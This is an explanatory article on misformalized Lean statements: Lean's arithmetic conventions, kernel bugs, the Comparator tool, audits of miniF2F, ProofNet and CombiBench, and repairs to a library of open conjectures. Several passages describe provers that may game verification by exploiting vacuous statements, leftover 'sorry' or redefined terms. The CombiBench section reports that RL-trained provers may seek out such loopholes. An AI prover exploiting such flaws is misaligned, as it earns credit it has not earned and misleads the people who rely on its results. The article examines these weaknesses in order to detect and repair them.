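# Misformalized statements and vacuous machine proofs of informally posed conjectures

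## What a proof checker certifies and how a formal statement can miss its question

A misformalization is a mathematical statement, written in a language that a computer can check, that does not match the question it was meant to express. A proof of it can be correct in every step and still leave the question open. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that engineers who verify software have long faced the same problem, since a proof that a program meets its specification is only as good as the specification.

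The problem has become more pressing in mathematics because AI systems now write formal proofs faster than people can read them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of code that AI had generated in 11 days, as Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Around 45% came with some checkable code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Hardly anyone will read 13 million lines of proof, and with a proof checker nobody needs to, but somebody still has to read the statement that was proved.

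The informal question is the problem its author posed in ordinary language, as the author meant it. The formal statement is the proposition given to a machine to prove or disprove. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the same problem as the informal question, and otherwise it is a misformalization. A prover is an AI system that searches for formal proofs. Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical language into a formal language.

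### Lean, its kernel and its library

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, while at Microsoft. Several such systems exist, but mathematicians mostly use Lean. They write both statements and proofs in it, and the computer checks the proofs down to the basic rules of logic, which would take far too many steps by hand. Formalizing a proof used to be slow even with a computer. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

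Most of Lean exists to make proofs easier to write, including its tactics, which are small programs that fill in proof steps. Trust in a finished proof depends on the kernel, a small core that checks each step. A buggy tactic can do little harm, because the kernel should reject any bad proof it produces.

Mathlib is Lean's main library of reviewed definitions and theorems. Hales reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. If a statement uses Mathlib's definition of "prime", a reader can rely on experts having checked that definition, but the reader has to check any new definitions the author wrote, along with the statement itself.

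Lean treats a statement and its proof as separate things, though mathematicians happily call both "a theorem". Buzzard illustrates the difference with two lines of code that define a proposition named after Fermat's Last Theorem. For all `a`, `b`, `c` and `n` in ℕ, the natural numbers, it asserts:

`n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It looks right and Lean compiles it, but compiling only shows that it is a well-formed proposition. No proof of it would compile, and it is easy to disprove. Requiring `a`, `b` and `c` to be positive fixes it.

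Lean also lets a writer leave out a proof by putting the word `sorry` in its place, and it accepts the file with a warning. People usually write down open conjectures this way, but other code in the same project can then cite the unproved statement as if it had been proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a prover trained to maximize its score can exploit this, and they recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which declares a statement without making it available for use.

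`sorry` relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`. An axiom is a proposition that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new one, and Lean cannot check that it is true or even consistent with the others. An example in the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* declares a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third concerns quotients, which treat related objects as the same. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. If `sorryAx` is in the list, the theorem's proof is incomplete or uses a result whose proof is.

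### From the question to the headline

Suppose a careless researcher gives Buzzard's two lines to a prover. The informal question is whether two positive whole numbers, each raised to the same power greater than two, can add up to another whole number raised to that power. The researcher's formal statement omits the word "positive", so the prover can use zeros to disprove it. The kernel correctly accepts the disproof, but the researcher wrongly reports that AI has refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

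The kernel certified only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which here is the negation of the two lines. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this point the trust boundary. Everything before or after it needs another kind of check.

An informal problem may contain an error before anyone formalizes it in Lean, and a faithful translation will preserve that error. ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, includes one about the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. With *u* = *y* − 2*x*, the problem gives the general solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the source has swapped *x* and *u*. The values *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 solve the equation and give *u* = 2. The correct left-hand side, *u* + *x*√3, then equals 2 + √3, which is the right-hand side for *n* = 1. The printed left-hand side equals 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

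A result can also be misdescribed after the proof has been checked. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of them claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. But a reader who sees "comes with a Lean proof" next to the title could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

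### How a statement can fail

Most defects enter when somebody translates the question into Lean, and they do different kinds of damage.

A vacuous statement is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold, or because its conclusion is trivial. CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, once had a problem about a sequence *W* with smallest period *N*. To express "smallest", the formal statement assumed that no number below *N* is a period of *W*. This assumption could never hold, almost certainly because it included 0, which counts as a period of every sequence since shifting by zero places changes nothing. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could complete the proof without showing anything about *W*.

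A weakened statement is easier to prove than the informal question because it omits part of what the question asks. A typical case is a competition problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and then asks when the two sides are equal. One formal version in the benchmarks included only the inequality, so a prover could get full credit without finding when equality holds.

A formal statement can also be false when the original is true, like Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In a benchmark of known theorems, such an item is impossible to prove. The effect is worse with an open conjecture, because provers can usually try to disprove a statement as well as prove it, and an easy disproof of the formal statement may look like a new result about the conjecture.

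Finally, the formal statement may be about something other than the original question. In Lean, division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so 21 / 5 = 4. If *a* and *b* are natural numbers, (*a* + *b*) / 2 is therefore their average rounded down. A conjecture about averages written this way becomes one about rounded averages, which might be harder, easier, or unrelated.

An omission can make a formal statement easier or harder to prove, depending on what is left out. The statement becomes easier if it lacks part of the conclusion, or a condition on an object that the prover has to find, since more objects will then do. Without one of its hypotheses, the statement claims more, so it becomes harder to prove or false. Judging the effect requires working through the mathematics, and careful auditors can get it wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, for example, mistakenly call a hypothesis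 essential in a linear algebra exercise whose formal version omits that the space *V* is finite-dimensional. The exercise only needs a complement to a subspace, and with the axiom of choice, which Lean assumes, every subspace of every vector space has one, so the formal version is a true generalization of the exercise.

### Two minus three is zero

Some of the worst mismatches come from expressions that look the same in Lean as on paper. Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 in the natural numbers and 5 / 0 as 0, although on paper the first has no natural-number value and the second is undefined. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* states that subtraction gives zero whenever the result would be less than zero. The real square root of −1 is also 0 in Lean.

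In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers must return a natural number even when the true difference is negative. Buzzard argued in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) that the alternatives, such as functions that are sometimes undefined, are harder to work with in practice. He also argued that the filler value does not matter to mathematicians, since Lean has only extended subtraction to cases where nobody would use it.

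That seems right for somebody who is proving theorems and knows the convention, but it is less reassuring for somebody who is copying a formula out of a paper. A paper's author who writes *a* − *b* for natural numbers has in mind that *a* is at least *b*, and usually doesn't say so. If the translator doesn't add the condition, Lean takes *a* − *b* to be 0 whenever *a* is less than *b*. Lean also takes the reciprocal of the real number 0 to be 0, so a conjecture that some real number has reciprocal 0 could be proved immediately.

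Typing errors can also change a formal statement. Lean's auto-implicit feature can treat an undeclared name as a new variable and add it to the statement without warning. This saves effort when the new variable is intended, but when an AI translator mistypes a name, the file may still compile with an extra variable unrelated to the problem.

### A Goldbach theorem that isn't

The Goldbach conjecture, which remains unproven, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In December 2026 an independent researcher wrote a deliberately wrong version of it to test whether the strictest available checks would accept it. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) describes the experiment.

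The intended claim covers even numbers *n* from 6 upwards: there are two odd primes *p* and *q* with

*p* + *q* = *n*.

Karazoupis kept the even numbers, kept Lean's real definition of a prime, added no axioms and used no `sorry`. The one change was to replace the equation with a difference:

(*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

On paper, *p* + *q* − *n* = 0 is the same equation as *p* + *q* = *n*. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would otherwise be negative, so the formal statement requires only two odd primes whose sum is at most *n*. For *n* = 6, the pair *p* = *q* = 3 is a Goldbach decomposition. For *n* = 20, the same pair satisfies the formal statement because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 to 0, even though 3 + 3 is not 20. The pair works for every even *n* from 6 on, which makes the formal statement easy to prove.

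Karazoupis submitted it to Comparator Live, a version of Lean's strictest proof-checking tool, where it passed all six kernel checks. In a separate calculation with ordinary integers, where 6 − 20 is −14, the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 even targets tested, all except the number 6.

This example was built to fail, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen. A Lean user who read the statement with subtraction in mind would probably catch the error in seconds. But the example shows how small a change can make a famous open problem trivial. Every definition was standard, the proof was correct, and the error came from a rearrangement that any mathematician makes without thinking.

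### When the checker itself is at fault

A bug in the checking software can also let a false result through, but this is a separate problem from a misformalized statement and needs a different fix. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug in `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful theorem. It could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel in the ordinary way. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, depended on this bug. Another bug was in the kernel itself. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd *n* with 3*n* + 1 always leads to 1. The kernel had failed to check part of one unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement. According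 to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. They have also fixed the `apply?` bug.

Checking proofs with several independently written kernels is a good defense against bugs of this kind, though the Collatz disproof also passed an outdated version of one such kernel, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under close human supervision, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. That proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Compiler bugs also remain possible, so the developers made another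 version in a different programming language.

None of this helps with the Goldbach example. Six kernel checks passed it and sixty would have, because the proof is correct.

### What Comparator guarantees

Comparator is a tool that accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the trusted statement from permitted axioms. It exists because a prover under pressure to succeed might cheat, and Lean is flexible enough to allow this in many ways. A submission could prove a theorem that merely resembles the target, redefine a term in the statement so that the statement becomes trivial, or use a setting that skips the kernel.

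Someone first writes a challenge file, which contains the statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. This must be done in an environment the prover cannot tamper with. The prover then submits a solution file. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot reach the rest of the system, and checks that the statements and every definition they use match the challenge exactly. It runs the proofs through one or more kernels. It also rejects any axiom not on the permitted list, which catches a leftover `sorry`.

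This is a strong guarantee about the proof. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledge that the kernel bug of July 2026 could get around it, but that bug has been fixed. Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the right question. The official guidance, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, says Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but "not whether it is the intended statement", and it lists human error in the challenge file among the things that can still go wrong.

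Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use Comparator in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Their section on proof checking lists what remains trusted: the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. The list omits the formal statements because the procedure starts from "our trusted Lean statement", which makes it easy to overlook that the statements need a separate check. For the 18 conjectures that the benchmark's makers autoformalized themselves, Bloom read each statement and compared it with the original problem.

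The amount of reading this takes varies widely. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in November 2026 has a statement of about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. The line on the Riemann zeta function comes from Mathlib, and other people have examined it closely. Three more lines cover a related family of functions. Two of these use a strict inequality to exclude zeros that would otherwise make the statement false, so even in a statement this short, a reader has to notice the difference between < and ≤.

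A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification. He remarks on Xena that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believed, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable. The argument is much weaker for an open conjecture, because nobody knows beforehand which answer to expect, and an unexpectedly easy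 proof may be the first sign that the statement is wrong.

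## Audits of theorem-proving benchmarks

Researchers measure provers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of already solved problems. Each item usually pairs an informal problem from a competition or textbook with a formal statement in Lean, and a prover gets credit if Lean accepts its proof. Because the answers are known, an auditor who finds a false formal statement can be fairly sure that the translation is wrong.

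Three audits from 2025 and 2026 looked for such errors across whole benchmarks. All found many, but they counted different things, and the largest count, 4,833, is the least useful measure of how common errors are.

### Ten thousand problems and 4,833 findings

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Content |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | Competition and textbook problems |
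| ProofNet | 371 | Undergraduate textbook exercises |
| FormalMath | 5,560 | Olympiad to undergraduate problems |
| CombiBench | 100 | Combinatorics problems |
| ProverBench | 325 | Mostly textbook and tutorial examples |

Other groups have ported, corrected and repackaged these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total. The auditors ran programs that search each statement for known hazards, such as a division whose denominator might be zero.

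The programs reported 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, which may be harmless; 1,518 concern possible division by zero and 796 concern subtraction of natural numbers. Only 398 findings are mechanically certified, for example by specific numbers that satisfy a statement's hypotheses but not its conclusion.

Neither number is an error rate, because some variants overlap and a single statement can trigger several warnings. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements split differently into training and test sets, so their 74 findings are counted twice. One FormalMath variant is a subset of the other.

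A further problem with the 398 certified findings is that half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. Declaring a statement as an axiom is a real fault in a benchmark, because a prover can get credit for the statement simply by citing it, but the statement itself may be correct. The paper's own example of a bad axiom declares that −*a*/(1 + *a*) > −1 whenever *a* > −1, which is true because the left side equals 1/(1 + *a*) − 1 and 1/(1 + *a*) is positive.

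Without the axioms, 199 certified findings remain, including 79 counterexamples. The full version of FormalMath has 141 certified findings, so the programs certified an error in at most 2.5% of its problems. The true share of misformalizations is probably considerably higher, since these programs can't check whether a true statement with consistent hypotheses matches the original problem.

The number of warnings isn't a good guide to a benchmark's quality. The audit includes two versions of the same miniF2F repository, one from November 2023 and one from after its maintainer had fixed some statements. From the first version to the second, certified findings fell from 13 to 6, while total findings rose from 79 to 135.

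People who read the statements find other kinds of errors. In May 2025, Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive checked ProverBench items by hand. One item asks for a proof that every real number α has infinitely many pairs of positive integers *p* and *q* with |α − *p*/*q*| < 1/*q*². The informal problem is already false, because when α is −2, the left side is always greater than 2 and the right side is never more than 1. The formal version also has two unused variables and doesn't require the pairs to be different, so a prover could use the same pair repeatedly.

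In one FormalMath problem, Lean's convention for subtracting natural numbers makes a true statement false. The problem defines *M* as the set of numbers *a*² + 1 and *N* as the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. *M* contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. Since *b*² − 4*b* + 5 equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, *N* contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the correct answer is that *M* lies inside *N*. The formal version uses natural numbers, where Lean replaces any negative result of subtraction with 0, so *b*² − 4*b* evaluates to 0 for *b* from 1 to 4. *N* then becomes 5, 10, 17 and so on. Without 1 and 2, *N* lies inside *M*, and the formal statement that *M* lies inside *N* is false.

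### A word with no smallest period

The clearest case of a prover using a flawed statement comes from the CombiBench problem mentioned earlier, about a sequence and its smallest period. The problem was a candidate for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The problem concerns an infinite word *W* made of the letters *a* and *b*, which repeats with smallest period *N*. A finite word *U* is "ubiquitous" if *W* contains all four of the words *Ua*, *Ub*, *aU* and *bU*. If *N* is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer *n*, the contestant has to show that *W* has at least *n* ubiquitous words. For example, the word that repeats *aab* has period 3, which is greater than 2¹, so it must have at least one ubiquitous word. The letter *a* is one, because *aa*, *ab* and *ba* all appear.

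The formal statement assumed that *N* is a period of *W* and that no *N*′ less than *N* is a period of *W*. The second hypothesis wrongly covers *N*′ = 0, which is a period of every word.

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Since *n* is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. *N* is greater than that, so *N* is at least 3 and 0 is less than *N*.
2. By the second hypothesis, 0 is therefore not a period of *W*.
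3. By the definition of a period, 0 is a period of *W*.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof by an unnamed model that follows these steps and then derives the conclusion from the contradiction, without mentioning ubiquitous words. Requiring *N*′ to be greater than 0 fixes the error, and CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

The auditors also list a FormalMath problem whose formal version fails to exclude *n* = 0. In the informal problem, the terms *a*_d of a sequence, summed over all divisors *d* of *n*, equal 2ⁿ for every positive *n*, and the task is to show that *n* divides *a*_n. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at *n* = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The formal hypothesis therefore requires 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it and the statement is vacuous.

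Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the CombiBench proof an exploit, and they write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". That may well be right, but their audit doesn't test it. Looking for a contradiction among the hypotheses is an ordinary way to start a proof, and training that rewards any accepted proof will favor a short one, so the model could have found this proof without looking for a loophole. An audit examines statements, so it can estimate how many are flawed. Testing whether provers seek out the flaws would require studying the provers, perhaps by giving them flawed and repaired versions of the same problems and comparing what they try first.

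### More than half of ProofNet

*Ground False* (2026) examined 367 formalizations from the ProofNet benchmark and found that 104 (28%) are false. Another 100 (27%) are not false but don't match the informal exercise. In total, 204 (56%) are misformalized.

This is the best available figure for how common errors are in a widely used benchmark, because it counts each statement once and includes errors of meaning. Mechanical checks catch few of these errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified only 5 findings in the original ProofNet. The two teams may have used different ports of the benchmark, but that could hardly explain a gap between 5 and 104.

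*Ground False* classifies the errors along three axes: provability (whether the formal statement can be proved), logical strength (how strong it is compared with the informal exercise), and root cause (the mistake that produced the error).

The first problem, from group theory, is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* dividing 312. A Sylow *p*-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of *p*, and the intended solution takes *p* = 13. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 13, so there is only one, which makes it normal. The formal statement is too weak because it omits the conditions that *p* is prime and divides 312. A prover can therefore choose *p* = 1 and use the subgroup containing only the identity.

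The second is an inequality from linear algebra:

(Σ *a*_j *b*_j)² ≤ (Σ *j* *a*_j²)(Σ *b*_j²/*j*),

where *j* runs from 1 to *n*. In the formal version the index runs from 0 to *n* − 1. If *n* = 1, the only index is 0. Then the first sum on the right is 0 because it is multiplied by 0, and the second is 0 because Lean evaluates division by zero to 0. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the statement claims that 1 ≤ 0. It is false and claims too much, and the cause is counting from 0.

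Distinguishing weak statements from false ones is more useful than labeling both "wrong", because they distort scores in opposite directions and the repair depends on the cause.

Developers also use ProofNet to evaluate autoformalization systems, which makes its errors more serious. They compare a machine's translation of an exercise with ProofNet's formal statement, and count the translation as correct if the two are equivalent. A faithful translation therefore fails whenever ProofNet's statement is wrong, so even a perfect system would score below 100%. An incorrect translation can also pass if it is equivalent to an incorrect reference. *Ground False* reports that both effects make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

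The team's method combines attempts to prove or refute each statement in Lean with a language-model judge and human review. When the team applied it to six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. The team attributes most of this variation to how carefully each benchmark was built. The 4.8% figure shows that people can build a benchmark with far fewer errors than ProofNet has. The team describes judgments of faithfulness as inherently subjective, so some disagreement will remain however carefully a benchmark is built.

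### miniF2F and its repairs

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh considered what an AI system would have to do as a contestant in a real olympiad. It would receive each problem in ordinary language, translate it into Lean and prove the translation, and it would get credit only if the translation matched the original.

The best combination of translation and proving systems that Ospanov and colleagues tested on miniF2F reached about 36% accuracy. The best published accuracies on the benchmark were 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which would give about 67% for the two together if they were independent.

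Part of the gap arose because a language model had judged the translations behind the 97% figure, which human experts put at 66%. The rest came largely from miniF2F itself, where the formal and informal statements disagreed in more than half of the 488 problems. Many of the formal statements were easier than the originals, and provers had been scored on these easier versions. Faithful translations of the informal problems were therefore harder than the problems the provers had been tested on.

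The audit also found 16 formal statements that nobody could prove. A missing pair of parentheses was enough to spoil one of them. Another starts from the equation

*r*^(1/3) + 1/*r*^(1/3) = 3

for a real number *r* and asks for a proof that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. In school mathematics, the cube root of −8 is −2, and *r* has to be positive for the equation to hold. Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers differently, to fit with complex numbers, and in Lean (−8)^(1/3) is 1. The equation then has negative solutions too, one of them near *r* = −143.6. For a negative *r*, *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is negative and can't be 5778.

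Some of the changes in the corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, are more debatable. A 1990 competition problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The original formal statement included the hypotheses that the three denominators are not zero, and the auditors removed them as simplifications that the contestants didn't have. But a contestant would take them for granted, because the equation makes no sense if a denominator is zero. Without them, the prover has to handle three cases that exist only because Lean allows division by zero. An auditor with a different view of what counts as faithful would have kept the hypotheses and counted fewer errors.

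The best full pipeline reached 70% on the corrected benchmark. The paper's abstract gives 40% for the comparable result on the original, slightly above the 36% it mentions first. Not all of the improvement comes from better formal statements, because the auditors also rewrote informal problems. Two translation systems failed to formalize a problem containing an infinite nested square root written with three dots, but one of them succeeded after the auditors replaced the dots with an explicit sequence. The auditors also produced two versions of the benchmark, and in one they added the answer to informal problems that had asked contestants to find it.

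The corrected version also contains errors. It turns multiple-choice questions into formal statements that list the options. For a 2021 question about logarithms, the informal options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, while the formal ones are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The mistake is harmless because the right answer, 2, is in both lists, but it went unnoticed in an audit meant to verify every statement.

Two of the audits also conflict, for unexplained reasons. Ospanov and colleagues provide a formal proof for every problem in miniF2F-v2, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report three counterexamples in each of its two versions. A statement with a correct proof has no counterexample, so either the audits used different releases or one result is mistaken.

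The more demanding version of miniF2F-v2 also repairs the competition problem mentioned earlier, whose formal version left out when the two sides of an inequality are equal. The solver must now fill in a blank with a condition and prove that equality holds exactly when the condition does. But a solver can fill in "the two sides are equal", which makes the statement trivial, and Lean will accept the proof. Better proofreading wouldn't prevent this, so a person still has to decide whether the condition answers the question.

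The company Harmonic had already released its own corrected miniF2F statements. Another corrected version is the repository *MiniF2F*, which Google DeepMind used to evaluate its prover AlphaProof. Its maintainers removed all known false statements, strengthened many others to match the English, and added the informal text next to each formal statement to make mismatches easier to spot. Because there are several versions, a score on "miniF2F" could refer to any of them, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that papers often don't specify which one they used.

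### What the errors do to scores

False statements in a benchmark lower a prover's score because no prover can solve them, while weakened or vacuous statements raise it. Repairing a benchmark can therefore raise or lower scores, and both effects appear in the miniF2F results for the same provers.

Ospanov and colleagues gave five provers 32 attempts at each problem on both the original test set and the corrected one. They sorted the repaired problems into those that had been unprovable, simplified, or "excessively simplified". The table shows how many problems two of the provers solved in the original set and in the corrected version that supplies the answers. The totals come from the published percentages, and the last row gives the remainder, assuming the groups don't overlap.

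| miniF2F test problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 244 | 179 → 166 | 200 → 181 |
| 13 unprovable | 0 → 5 | 0 → 8 |
| 40 simplified | 36 → 29 | 37 → 33 |
| 45 excessively simplified | 37 → 27 | 42 → 36 |
| Remaining 146 | 106 → 105 | 121 → 104 |

DeepSeek's prover gained 5 problems that had been impossible and lost 17 that had been too easy. Its total fell by 13, so the repairs explain nearly all of the change. They explain much less of the change for Goedel-V2, which lost 17 problems outside the three groups. Luck may account for some of that, since a prover can solve a problem in one set of 32 attempts and miss it in the next. The five provers ranked in the same order before and after the repairs, which suggests that the errors in miniF2F distorted the provers' scores more than their ranking.

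Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the two effects separately. For the first, they chose 20 problems with certified errors from four datasets and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Neither had solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, so the experiment measures only how many of the corrected problems these two provers could solve. Both are small models by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger prover would probably have solved more.

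*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) corrected the ProofNet benchmark to produce ProofNet#. Provers tested on both versions had lower pass rates on ProofNet#, where weakened statements had been repaired. The comparison was reported without figures, so the size of the drop is unknown.

That fall probably happened because a weak prover can't solve most of the exercises even when they are stated correctly, so it gains little from repairs to the false statements and loses the easy credit. A strong prover would gain more from the repairs. With 104 of 367 statements false, a perfect prover could solve at most 72% of the ProofNet version that *Ground False* examined. As provers improve, more of them will approach that limit, and the benchmark will stop distinguishing between them.

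In a November 2024 discussion of ProofNet's errors (Zulip Chat Archive), Jason Rute suggested that the task should probably have been to prove or disprove each statement. A prover could then get credit for refuting false statements, which would remove the ceiling they put on scores. This would not help with the 100 ProofNet statements that are unfaithful but not false. A prover that proves one of those gets full credit under either rule, and readers can't tell from the score or the proof that the exercise is still unsolved.

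## The repair record of a library of open conjectures

Formal Conjectures is an open-source library of Lean statements that Google DeepMind released in May 2025. Unlike miniF2F and ProofNet, it exists mainly for unsolved problems. According to the latest version of its paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), it has 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open research conjectures, 2,923 are research problems solved at least on paper, and 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small tests. Nearly half of the library comes from Erdős problems, and the next largest source is the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

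Other people use the library's statements as targets, so an error in one can carry over into their results. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 conjectures in their benchmark from the library. Having a statement on file before anyone has a proof also helps. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps, and a formal proof then confirmed it against the statement already in the library. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses the library's statement.

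### Why open conjectures are harder to state

Formalizing a theorem together with its proof also checks the statement thoroughly. If the statement lacks a hypothesis that the proof needs, the formal proof fails at the step that uses it. And as in the benchmark audits, a disproof of a known theorem's formal version shows that the translation is wrong.

Neither check works for an open conjecture, because there is no proof to follow, and a disproof of the formal statement could be either a discovery or the result of a bad translation.

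The maintainers partly make up for this by adding easier cases that people have already settled. For example, the Hadamard conjecture, which is still open, is that for every *k* there is a 4*k* × 4*k* grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. Contributors can state the known cases, up to *k* = 166, next to the general conjecture. If a prover refuted one of them, their shared definition would have to be wrong.

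### 291 repairs

Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the library. The maintainers sort them into six types, and into three levels based on how much of the fault lies with the translation rather than the source.

| Level | Type | What went wrong | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean reads an expression differently from how the writer meant it | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | Lean's numbers or operations behave differently from those on paper | 103 |
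| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer used a wrong quantifier or connective, or dropped a hypothesis | 140 |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mistake | 1 |

The 252 translation-level errors make up 87% of the total. In these cases the informal problem was accurate and explicit, so a careful reader who knew Lean could have found the error by comparing the problem with its Lean statement. The other 39 are harder to find because the informal text doesn't contain the intended question, and a Lean expert from another field may have no reason to suspect an error. The one mathematical error is in Erdős Problem 728, and the reporting errors include one in Problem 918.

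### Before and after

Erdős Problem 1054 is about adding up the divisors of a number *m* one at a time, starting with the smallest. It defines *f*(*n*) as the least *m* whose running total equals *n* at some point. So *f*(3) is 2, because the divisors of 2 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. One part of the problem asks whether the limit superior of *f*(*n*)/*n* is infinite, which means that *f*(*n*)/*n* takes arbitrarily large values. The repair moved one parenthesis:

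- Before: limsup (*f*(*n*)/*n* = ∞)
- After: limsup (*f*(*n*)/*n*) = ∞

The old version takes the limit superior of the claim "*f*(*n*)/*n* = ∞" instead of the number *f*(*n*)/*n*. Lean allows this, and the resulting statement means that the claim is true for infinitely many *n*. But *f*(*n*)/*n* is finite for every *n*, so the claim is never true, and a prover could have answered "no" almost immediately.

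*Erdős Problem #1054* (2026), a write-up of proofs from an online forum, also records that no suitable *m* exists for *n* = 2 or *n* = 5. Lean still needs a value for *f* in both cases. Any choice is harmless because two values can't affect a limit superior, but a reviewer can only confirm this after noticing that the values are missing.

A semantic error made one definition impossible to satisfy. It was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

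- Before: for every *i*, the coefficient of *x*^*i* is odd.
- After: for every *i* up to the degree, the coefficient of *x*^*i* is odd.

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and the coefficients above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial therefore met the old definition, so any conjecture about all such polynomials would have been vacuous.

Another faulty definition described groups with polynomial growth. It required the number of elements reachable in at most *n* steps to be at most *C* · *n*^*d* for every natural number *n*, including 0. Only the identity is reachable in zero steps, so the count is 1, but *C* · 0^*d* is 0 unless *d* is 0. With *d* = 0 the bound is a constant, so only finite groups could qualify. The repaired definition requires the bound only from *n* = 1.

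Standard Mathlib definitions can cause misformalizations too. Erdős Problem 274 is about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes. Its first formal version used Mathlib's `Partition`, which, when applied to subgroups, requires the pieces only to generate the group, a weaker condition than covering it. In the integers modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} generate all six elements, but their union contains only four. The definition is right for its own purpose, so Mathlib's reviewers would have had no reason to object.

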